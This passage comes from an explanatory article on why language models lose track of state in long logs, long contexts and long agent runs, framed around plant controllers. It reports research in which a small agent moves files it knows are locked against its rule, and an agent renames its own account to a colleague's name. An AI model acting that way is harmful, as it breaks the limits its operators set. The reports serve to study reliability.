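|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap bays 1 and 2 | B | A | C | D | E |
| Swap bays 2 and 3 | B | C | A | D | E |
| Swap bays 3 and 5 | B | C | E | D | A |
| Swap bays 1 and 3 | E | C | B | D | A |

The acid ends up in bay 5. The order of the swaps matters because the log lists them by bay, and what is in a bay depends on the earlier swaps. If the driver had made the first two swaps in the opposite order, the acid would have ended up in bay 2.

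If the controller overlooks the first swap but handles the other three correctly, it will record the acid as being in bay 3, where drum B actually is. Further swaps can't correct the record, because the same swap applied to two different arrangements always gives two different arrangements. The record stays wrong until somebody checks the drums or a second mistake happens to cancel the first.

Language models make this kind of mistake. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a model sorts five numbers by swapping neighbours. It chooses a legal second swap but writes down the wrong result, then applies the third swap correctly to the wrong list. In another example, the model alternates between two arrangements from step 15 onwards.

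### Why one pass through the network is not enough

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below for the current token and the earlier ones. A longer log gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers.

A transformer can work on many swaps in parallel, so it needs fewer layers than there are swaps. For example, the model could combine a swap of bays 1 and 2 and then a swap of bays 2 and 3 into a single rearrangement, without knowing which drums are in the bays. Each round of combining neighbouring pairs halves the list, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement, and twenty rounds are enough for a million. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes a proof that transformers can solve a broad family of such problems if the number of layers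 grows with the logarithm of the input's length. That growth is slow, but a finished model can't add layers, so it appears to fail on a long enough log.

Complexity theory makes this more precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. These circuits can grow wider as the input gets longer, but only polynomially, and they may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. NC1 contains everything in TC0, and researchers widely conjecture that it also contains problems outside TC0.

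*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a TC0 circuit can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that a fixed-depth method for it would provide one for every other problem in the class. If TC0 does not contain all of NC1, as is conjectured, no transformer can track five drums through logs of every length in a single pass. Five is the smallest number for which this argument holds, because the problem with four drums is in TC0.

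The theory concerns logs that grow without limit, so it doesn't give the log length at which a particular model fails. In experiments, models that answer immediately fail after very few swaps.

### Writing out the steps

A model can get round the limit by writing reasoning tokens, because each token adds another pass that can build on the last. For example, once it has written "B A C D E", it can read that line in its next pass and continue from the new arrangement instead of the original one.

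*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that extra reasoning steps add little to what a transformer can do if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including tracking the five drums. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a single-layer transformer can learn through standard training to track such rearrangements step by step.

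He and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to track rearrangements of five objects through 8 to 128 changes. The models solved every length with written steps. When the researchers erased the steps before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Filler text didn't help, so the benefit comes from the steps' content, not just the extra computation.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models on a puzzle with four lettered boxes and between 2 and 24 swaps. The models either gave the answer immediately or wrote out the full arrangement after every swap. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 4.2% of the time.

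| Model | 2 swaps, no steps (%) | 4 or more swaps, no steps (%) | 24 swaps, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.3 | 5.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 4.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 3.9 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.3 | 5.0 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 3.7 | 42.0 |

Without written steps, even the best models did no better than chance on puzzles with four or more swaps. A transformer could in principle solve the puzzle with four boxes in one pass, but these models haven't learned to, so the theoretical limit can't be the reason they fail. With written steps, the best of them made almost no mistakes.

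But the models also relied on their written working when it was wrong. When Xin replaced one line of a model's working with a wrong arrangement, Qwen3-14B gave the answer that followed from that line 99.6% of the time. No model returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of cases, although the original list of swaps was still in the prompt.

Accurate tracking therefore takes time. Suppose a model writes 30 tokens per swap, roughly the length of a line in Xin's format. At 64 tokens per second, 24 swaps take about 11 seconds and 1,000 swaps take almost eight minutes. Even at the 981 tokens per second that Cerebras reached with Kimi K2.6, 1,000 swaps take half a minute. It may not be possible to shorten this reasoning much. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of transformer, that many such problems need reasoning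 that grows in proportion to the length of the input. One of them is parity, which means working out whether something has happened an odd or even number of times, as with the drain valve that a crew keeps disconnecting and reconnecting.

A controller can spread the work out by writing one new line after each event, which takes about half a second. It then depends on the previous line being right.

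Decision models such as Jev don't get these extra steps, because they write nothing. The theorems of He and colleagues apply to Jev because it is a one-pass model. This matters little in Snake, where every request describes the current board, but it would matter in a job where the model has to work out the present state from a long history.

### StateBench's four levels

Many tracking problems are easier than following swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts such problems into four levels by how each update works.

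| Level | Example in code | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | Find the only value of x |
| Overwrite | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Find the latest value of x |
| Update from own value | `x = x + 5` | Combine all the updates to x |
| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | Follow values from one variable to another |

On the first two levels, a model can look up the answer in one place and ignore the rest of the history, but on the other two, almost any event may matter. The researchers measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. The median was 8% on the two easier levels and about 75% on the two harder ones. They made all four versions of each problem from the same original, so the versions have the same number of variables and have updates in the same positions.

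They then asked four leading models from September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) to write out the final state. All four did well on the first two levels. On the harder two, their accuracy fell as the problems grew, and reached chance when the input was between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long, or roughly 400 to 2,500 updates, judging by the benchmark's typical problems. Input length can explain at most part of this drop, because the same models did well on the easier levels.

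The paper describes the four as reasoning models but doesn't say how much reasoning they could write or whether they could run code. At 30 tokens per update, writing out every step would take between 12,000 and 75,000 tokens, so a model with a modest limit would have to skip steps. A model that could run code could solve every problem exactly with a short program. The results are good evidence that these models don't track long histories reliably in the tested set-up, but they don't show whether more reasoning would have fixed the problem.

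The TC0 limit doesn't explain the results well either. The paper proves that an idealised transformer can solve every third-level problem in a single pass, yet the leading models failed on that level too. On the fourth level, the one-pass limit doesn't apply to a model with enough reasoning tokens. The cause is more likely to be how developers train these models or how much they let the models write.

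### Models with a running memory

Recurrent networks are a natural alternative, because they keep an internal memory of fixed size and update it with every token. StateBench tested a modern version, Gated DeltaNet, and hybrids that combine it with transformer layers. These small models, with 275 million parameters, were trained on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested on problems with up to 64,000.

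The Gated DeltaNet models solved the first three levels at every length. They also learned to follow swaps at the lengths they had trained on, and the best version kept working up to about ten times those lengths. The transformers learned the first two levels but became unreliable on longer problems, and they never fully learned to follow swaps even at the training lengths. The hybrids did about as well as Gated DeltaNet.

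Ordinary training removed most of this advantage. The researchers compared two general-purpose models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and a hybrid trained on the same collection of text. Both did well on the first level, scored about 90% on the second, and did no better than chance on swaps at every length. A recurrent design makes long tracking possible, but a model trained on general text doesn't necessarily learn to do it.

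Another approach gives a transformer a recurrent memory for its reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes models that update an internal "thinking state" instead of writing a line for every change, so their context doesn't grow as they reason. On two simple tracking tasks, they did better than models that wrote out their steps when the sequences were longer than those in training. But an internal state is much harder for a supervisor to read and check against the log than a written line.

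### Looking up the answer at the end

A model that answers without reasoning could still keep a running record internally as it reads. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record in older open models. They told the models what was in seven boxes, listed objects being put in, removed or moved, and then asked what was in one box.

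They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the internal numbers of CodeLlama-13B. Just before the model answered, the probes were right almost 90% of the time about whether an object was in the box in question, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes were right less than 30% of the time about where each mentioned object was across all seven boxes. The model apparently gathered the facts about one box after it received the question, rather than keeping a full record along the way. The probes also showed no sign that the model applied the changes in order from layer to layer.

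This shortcut fails in a predictable way when something is removed. The model marks the removed object with a signal that makes it less likely to name that object later. The signal that affects its answer is attached to the object, not the box, so removing a pill from box 0 also makes the model less likely to report a pill in box 3. The standard test did not reveal this fault because each object appeared only once, so losing track of which box it came from caused no errors.

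Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new errors, then wrote 300 examples of each kind. The table shows how often the models left out an object that should have been in their answer.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction removes an object from a box it was never in | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56 | 27 |
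| Somebody removes an object and later puts it back | 62 | 1 |

Erasing the signal inside CodeLlama brought back the missing object in 66% of the failures of the first kind and 73% of the second. This is strong evidence that the signal causes many of those errors. The erasure worked in only 24% of failures of the third kind, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

The larger model did better in every row, and none of the models wrote any reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The same mechanism could still cause errors in a plant, where two pumps may be of the same type and a crew may take one out of service and later return it. A test log in which every item is unique and never returns after being removed would not reveal any of these errors.

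Written reasoning seems to change how a model gathers facts as well as how many steps it can take. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models counting items scattered through a long text. When the models reasoned in writing, they found the items one at a time and kept a compact running count, rather than collecting noisy evidence from many places at once as they did without reasoning.

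### Forgotten and invented updates

A model can get a record wrong by missing a change, losing a fact that should have stayed the same, or adding a change that never happened. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) separates these errors in experiments on the 2023 ChatGPT. After following an agent that opened boxes and took keys, the model reported the status of all ten boxes and ten keys.

In one version of the test, ChatGPT got 92% of the individual items right but produced a completely correct record only 22% of the time. These figures are consistent because, if 20 independent items were each right 92% of the time, all 20 would be right only 19% of the time. A controller may need the whole record, so a score for individual facts can make a model look much safer than it is.

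As the steps went on, most of the new errors involved items that the latest step hadn't changed. ChatGPT either repeated an earlier mistake or changed a correct entry for no reason. Sometimes an invented change happened to correct an old error, which inflated the score for individual items. When Yang let the model start from the state reached after several steps, instead of reading through those steps, the share of completely correct records rose from 22% to 46%, so the long history was a large part of the problem.

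Newer models have largely solved the short versions of such puzzles. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) asked models which of two people stood further along a line after up to ten swaps. GPT-3.5 was close to guessing after two swaps, while GPT-4o was right at least 96% of the time for every number of swaps from one to ten. By late 2026, leading models struggled mainly with histories of hundreds or thousands of updates.

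Video is harder. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), models watch cups change places and say which one hides a ball. When no cups moved, most models were almost always right. Accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap and soon fell to the level of guessing. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also made mistakes when nothing moved. They often identified the right cup at first, then described a long series of swaps that hadn't happened. They were almost always right when asked where the ball was at the start, so their mistakes came from inventing swaps, not from failing to see the ball.

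Models also keep old facts that a new event should have put in doubt. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday scenarios in which later information conflicts with something an assistant has stored about its user. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old fact was still true. They also had trouble recognising that one change can make other stored facts outdated. A plant controller with this weakness might record that a crew has drained a tank but keep an old note that the tank's pump is safe to run.

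### From a correct record to a safe action

A controller also has to act on its record. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with an agent that moves files but must never move a locked one. From time to time a background program changes a lock and reports which file it affected, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history, as with the drain valve.

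When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, 1.4% to 2.3% did, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the context. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning cut the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

The agent's earlier notes were a poor substitute for fresh reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi started with 75 situations in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a change that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file 10 times when its notes were hidden and 31 times when it could see them. With both its notes and fresh reasoning, it still did so 21 times. In all 21 cases the file's lock had also changed earlier in the history, so the agent may have confused the new change with an old one. In a repeat of the test, numbering the events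 and telling the agent that each was separate cut the errors from 26 to 13. This fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. An engineer can easily add such numbers to a real log.

Notes helped when they were still correct. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even when the agent also reasoned afresh. An agent should therefore keep its notes but check them against everything that has happened since.

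The most important result for control is that a model can have the correct state and still break the rule. The experimenters gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every file's status just before it acted, without letting it reason. On a set of saved situations, the share of its attempts that broke the rule fell from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when it did its own reasoning. The model could report correctly that a file was locked and then move it anyway. Storing the state outside the model can keep the record accurate, but it doesn't ensure that the model will act on it. Both models are small, so leading models may be better at this, but engineers should test the model's actions as well as the record.

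The agent also sometimes acted on reasoning that was wrong. In 114 situations, Qwen3-8B never moved a locked file when it used its own reasoning. When the experimenters substituted reasoning written for a history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file 43 times. A supervisor who reads the reasoning could in principle catch such an error before the command runs, if there is time.

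### How closely the puzzles resemble control

Few controllers have to track a thousand swaps without anyone checking the drums. The models do well on StateBench's second level, which is like tracking a sensor reading because each new value replaces the old one and the history no longer matters. The harder levels correspond to things that no sensor measures, such as whether a valve is connected or how much stock remains after a series of deliveries and withdrawals. Engineers can often avoid the harder problem by adding a sensor or a regular inspection, which also stops an old mistake from lasting indefinitely.

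Some ordinary work resembles the harder levels. StateBench examined short programs from CruxEval, a test of how well models understand code. In many of them, almost any intermediate value could affect the result, while in many others hardly any could. This suggests the puzzles are relevant to software, but no comparable measurement exists for plant or hospital logs.

Wording also affects how well a model tracks state. Some small models had near-perfect scores on the easiest level when the text described "magic numbers", but scored near chance when the same sequence described spreadsheet cells. A good score on one kind of log is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another, so engineers need to test it on logs written in the style it will read.

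The puzzles are also easier than real work in that their logs record every event, correctly and in order. If a crew disconnects the drain valve and forgets to log it, a model that tracks the log perfectly will still conclude that the valve is connected.

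## Long contexts: why accuracy falls as the input grows

Even a log that records every event correctly keeps growing. If a controller adds a 30-token line every second, the log reaches a million tokens, about the most that leading models accept, in just over nine hours. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context window (the most the model can take in at once) of 1 million tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

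A model's advertised context window is the longest input it will accept. Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that a model can support long inputs without using them well, and that earlier long-context models failed at tasks as simple as finding one fact in a long text. Accuracy can fall as the input grows even when the task gets no harder. This is called long-context degradation.

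### How attention gets diluted

A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to select information from its context. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head scores the earlier tokens by comparing them with the current one. A function called softmax turns a head's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head passes on a mixture of information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights.

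Suppose one token holds the answer and scores D points higher than n other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

e^D / (e^D + n)

With D = 10, the weight is about 0.96 when there are 1,000 other tokens, 0.18 when there are 100,000, and 0.02 when there are a million. At a million, the answer is still in the context and its score is the same, but almost everything the head passes on is irrelevant.

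Real models can counter this in several ways. To keep the weight at 0.96 among a million tokens instead of a thousand, D only has to rise from 10 to about 17, and training on long texts can teach a model to separate its scores that widely. Meta's Llama 4 also scales up the scores in some layers as the input gets longer. Other designs reduce n. Many models have layers that read only the most recent tokens, and DeepSeek V3.2 selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one and ignores the rest. With D = 10 and 2,048 tokens, the right token gets a weight of 0.91 however long the input is, provided the model selects it. A model also has many heads, and only some need to find the answer.

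The formula also shows why similar-looking text does more harm than unrelated text. If 64 other tokens score only 2 points below the right token, the right token's weight is 0.10. This is lower than its weight among 100,000 tokens that score 10 points below it.

Many models use rotary position encoding, which makes the attention score for a pair of tokens also depend on the distance between them. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score doesn't always fall as distance grows, so a newer entry can score lower than an older one with the same content. Very long distances are also rare in training, and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes part of the fall in accuracy to this.

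### Tests that change only the length

Longer documents usually come with harder questions, so lower scores on them may not be caused by length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) kept the task the same and varied only the amount of text around it. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

In the main test, the experimenters hid a sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked the models a question that the sentence answered. They used eight input lengths and put the sentence in 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the wording of the question and the hidden sentence was less similar. The models did well on the same questions when the input was short, so the questions weren't too hard.

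Models were less accurate at finding a sentence hidden in a long text when one misleading sentence was added, and adding four lowered accuracy further. The hidden sentence gave the best writing tip its author had received from a college classmate. One misleading sentence gave a professor's tip, and another gave a classmate's tip that the author no longer considered the best. When they weren't sure, Claude models tended to say they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. A plant log is full of similar sentences, such as a reading from the neighbouring tank or a target level that the operator has since changed.

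All 18 models did better when the experimenters shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Shuffling doesn't change the number of tokens, so the simple dilution formula can't explain this result, and Chroma doesn't offer a definite explanation.

The study also used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once from the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning before answering helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. In one case Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the necessary dates, although it did.

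In the simplest test, models had to copy out a list that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. They got worse as the list grew, and some began to write words that weren't in the list. They placed the different word most accurately when it came near the beginning. In the hidden-sentence test, position made no notable difference. The 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* found that models used information least well when it was in the middle of a long input. Position effects therefore seem to depend on the task and the model.

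Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do badly when they get too much text. But Du and colleagues, who work at universities, Amazon and a US national laboratory, reached a similar conclusion with a stricter design. They wanted to know whether models fail because they can't find the relevant information or because they can't use it.

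In one study, researchers split short problems into the facts and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted only word-for-word matches as correct. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percentage points. On a task that only required adding three numbers from a list, 7,000 tokens lowered its accuracy by 59 percentage points from 96%, while its recitation score fell by 8 points.

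Du and colleagues replaced the unrelated essays in the input with blank spaces because the essays might distract a model, but accuracy still fell as the input grew. In one example, the model correctly calculated that x₂ was 100, then answered that the problem couldn't be solved because x₂ was unknown.

They then hid the filler from the model, so it could attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short problem. But these were 30,000 positions apart.

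| Task | Llama, short (%) | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens (%) | Mistral, short (%) | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice exam | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Dilution can't have caused these losses, because the extra tokens had no weight. Distance is the likely cause, which fits the idea that training gave these models little practice at such distances. But distance isn't the only problem, because accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when the experimenters put the blank spaces first and kept the facts right next to the question. Long inputs therefore seem to expose at least two separate faults, and fixing one may not fix the other.

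Llama and Mistral are small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models of the time did better. With 30,000 blank spaces in the input, GPT-4o still added the listed numbers perfectly, but its score on school mathematics fell by 7 points, while Gemini 2.0's rose by 6.

The word "perfect" in the paper's title also needs qualifying, because the recitation test shows that a model can find the facts when asked for them, but not that it finds them while solving the problem. The paper's remedy suggests that this difference matters. The model first recites the relevant facts, then solves the problem from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, but on an established test of long documents it raised GPT-4o's score by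 at most 4 points. The method also requires two calls to the model, which adds delay.

### Old readings that compete with the new one

Most control decisions depend on the newest sensor reading. The log also contains thousands of earlier readings from the same sensor, which are close to the worst possible distractors because they have the same format and each was once the right answer.

Guo and colleagues repeatedly changed a variable's value in a prompt and then asked for the current one. They added unrelated lines to keep prompts the same length regardless of the number of updates. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when there were no updates and got steadily worse as old values accumulated. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old value of the right variable, a mistake the researchers call stale binding.

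Larger models could handle more updates before failing. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, each time giving one of the two most recent old values. The second-newest reading may be close enough for a tank that fills slowly, but it would show a valve that has just opened as closed. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even when it reasoned briefly first. GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right, so newer reasoning models seem to avoid the basic problem at this scale.

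The researchers then looked inside smaller open models to find out why they gave old values. Probes, the simple classifiers that Tang and colleagues used to look for a running record of boxes, could still read the current value from a model's internal numbers just before it gave a wrong answer. On average, the probes assigned the current value a probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% in a control with scrambled labels. The models still held the current value but selected the wrong one.

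Attention seems to be where the selection goes wrong. Guo and colleagues measured how much of the attention on a variable's values went to the old ones:

old share = attention to old values / (attention to old values + attention to the current value)

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, after adjusting for length. That is only a correlation, so they also switched off the heads that most favoured old values in Pythia-160M, a very small model. This corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors in new examples, while switching off random heads in the same layers corrected 8.7%.

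As with dilution, if the current value and k old values all get the same score, the current one receives 1/(k + 1) of the attention they share, or about 1.5% with 64 old values. Each new reading added to the log reduces this share, even though nothing about the current reading has changed.

Repeating an old value close to the question can make a model more likely to give that value as the answer. When a dialogue mentioned an earlier preference near the end and clearly described it as outdated, Qwen gave the old value 36.7% of the time, compared with 14.8% when the same mention was further back. GPT-4o never made this mistake in either case. An engineer using a small model should still avoid ending a prompt with a summary of earlier alarms.

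Restating the current value just before the question raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 5.4% to 98.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 41.7% to 65.4%, perhaps because the old values were still in the context. Adjusting Llama's attention directly towards the current value raised its accuracy to 88.6%, but this requires access to the model's internals and a program that can identify the current value. A harness with such a program could leave out the old readings instead. If the controller needs the rate at which the level is rising, ordinary code can calculate it and add that one number to the prompt.

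Guo and colleagues tested frontier models on a harder version. They wrote warehouse and software-release logs in which 2,048 operations moved items between 16 slots, then asked what was in a particular slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, though nine of its responses hit the length limit before it finished. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final state instead of the log.

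This is strong evidence that the models couldn't work out the state from the history, but weaker evidence that they confuse old readings with new ones. Each move in these logs depends on the earlier ones, as with the five drums, so the correct answer may never have appeared next to the slot's name. A sensor log, by contrast, contains the newest reading explicitly.

### What newer models can do

Laboratories now usually measure long-context ability with MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem on one subject. It must reproduce the answer to one of those requests, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) describes the version with eight matching requests as the hardest. This test is much better than finding a single odd sentence, because the seven other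 answers closely resemble the right one and the model has to keep track of their order.

The scores below come from OpenAI and show how quickly its models have improved since March 2026.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (%) | 512,000 to 1 million tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so its accuracy fell by more than 60 points from those to the longest inputs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model loses fewer than 4 points even on the longest inputs. Willison comments that OpenAI may have solved one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems fair for the task of finding a specific passage among similar ones.

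Progress hasn't been steady at every company, however. CodingFleet reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%. It describes the drop as a deliberate trade-off for honesty. An engineer who upgrades to a newer version of a model therefore has to repeat the tests on long inputs.

Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists three published scores for GPT-5.2 at around 256,000 tokens: 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9%. They differ because the testers had the model do different amounts of reasoning and averaged the results in different ways.

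High retrieval scores don't guarantee good reasoning over the same amount of text. GraphWalks, another long-context test, gives the model a huge list of one-way links between points. One task is to name every point that links directly to a given one. The other, called breadth-first search, is to start at one point and follow the links outwards step by step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), quoted by Agentpedia, reports that with inputs of a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on direct links but 79.4 on breadth-first search. Scores fall for both missing and wrongly included points.

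On breadth-first search with 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 scored 91.1. The fall to 79.4 can't be attributed to length alone, because a longer input in this test also means a larger network to search, as Chroma points out. The gap between the two tasks at a million tokens is more informative, because both inputs are the same length.

The contrast is even sharper for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 91.5% on MRCR with inputs of up to 512,000 tokens but correctly answered fewer than a quarter of the questions about the warehouse and software-release logs. Those logs were probably much shorter, judging by their sample entries. Leading models also failed StateBench's harder levels on far shorter inputs. A low retrieval score is a good reason to reject a model for this work, because a model can't reason about a log entry it can't find. But a high score is only weak evidence that the model can combine a thousand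 entries.

Rules of thumb about usable context length aren't much help, because the usable length depends on the task. CodingFleet repeats an estimate that models can reliably use 50% to 65% of their advertised context. But GPT-6 Astra can retrieve passages across almost all of its window, while GPT-5.6 Sol loses track of a warehouse within a small part of its own.

Noticing that something is missing is a separate skill. Willison's *AbsenceBench* describes a 2025 benchmark in which models receive a text and a copy with parts removed, and must identify the missing parts. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%, and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 71.2% but scored only 30.9% on changes to software. A plausible explanation is that a missing line leaves no token for the model to attend to. These models are old, but the task is close to checking whether a crew forgot to log a step. Ordinary code can do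 part of that check by looking for gaps in the entry numbers.

Reaching the best scores may also take more time than a controller has. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, and doesn't give the time taken for the long-context tests. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort takes 232 seconds on average to begin its answer, almost eight times as long as the water tank takes to overflow.

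## Long runs: how errors accumulate and how reliability is demonstrated

A controller's log gets long because the controller has been running for a long time, and every step of a long run is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a task has n steps that each depend on the one before, and a model gets each step right with probability p. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, and all of them with probability

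p^n

If steps fail independently, a model that gets 99 steps in 100 right would finish a 196-step task without a mistake only about 14% of the time (0.99^196 ≈ 0.14). To finish it 99% of the time, the model could make only about one mistake in 20,000 steps.

The rule also means that small improvements matter a great deal, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The longest task that a model can complete with probability s has

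n = ln s / ln p

steps. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. The difference would hardly show on a short test, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

The rule assumes that p is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. In practice, an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much repairs can help. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing an irreversible failure. Without repairs, a run has about a 10% chance of lasting 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, that chance rises to about 60%.

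The agents they studied rarely made such repairs. In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because all 95 runs failed, these figures don't show how often agents repair mistakes in runs that succeed.

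Repairing a mistake also requires finding it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six leading models to identify the step at which a long run went wrong. On software engineering runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B found the exact step less than a fifth of the time, and the task got harder as runs got longer. Judging whether a run contained an error was much easier, so an agent may detect an error without being able to identify which step to undo.

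### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant during a run. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

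Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that models learn to continue their context in the most probable way, so a history full of mistakes makes them more likely to produce another.

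Larger models had the same weakness. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but got worse as the researchers added errors. But when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The scoring counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so this result shows that old mistakes stopped causing new ones but not that the models corrected the total.

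Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single response. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Under the p^n rule, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

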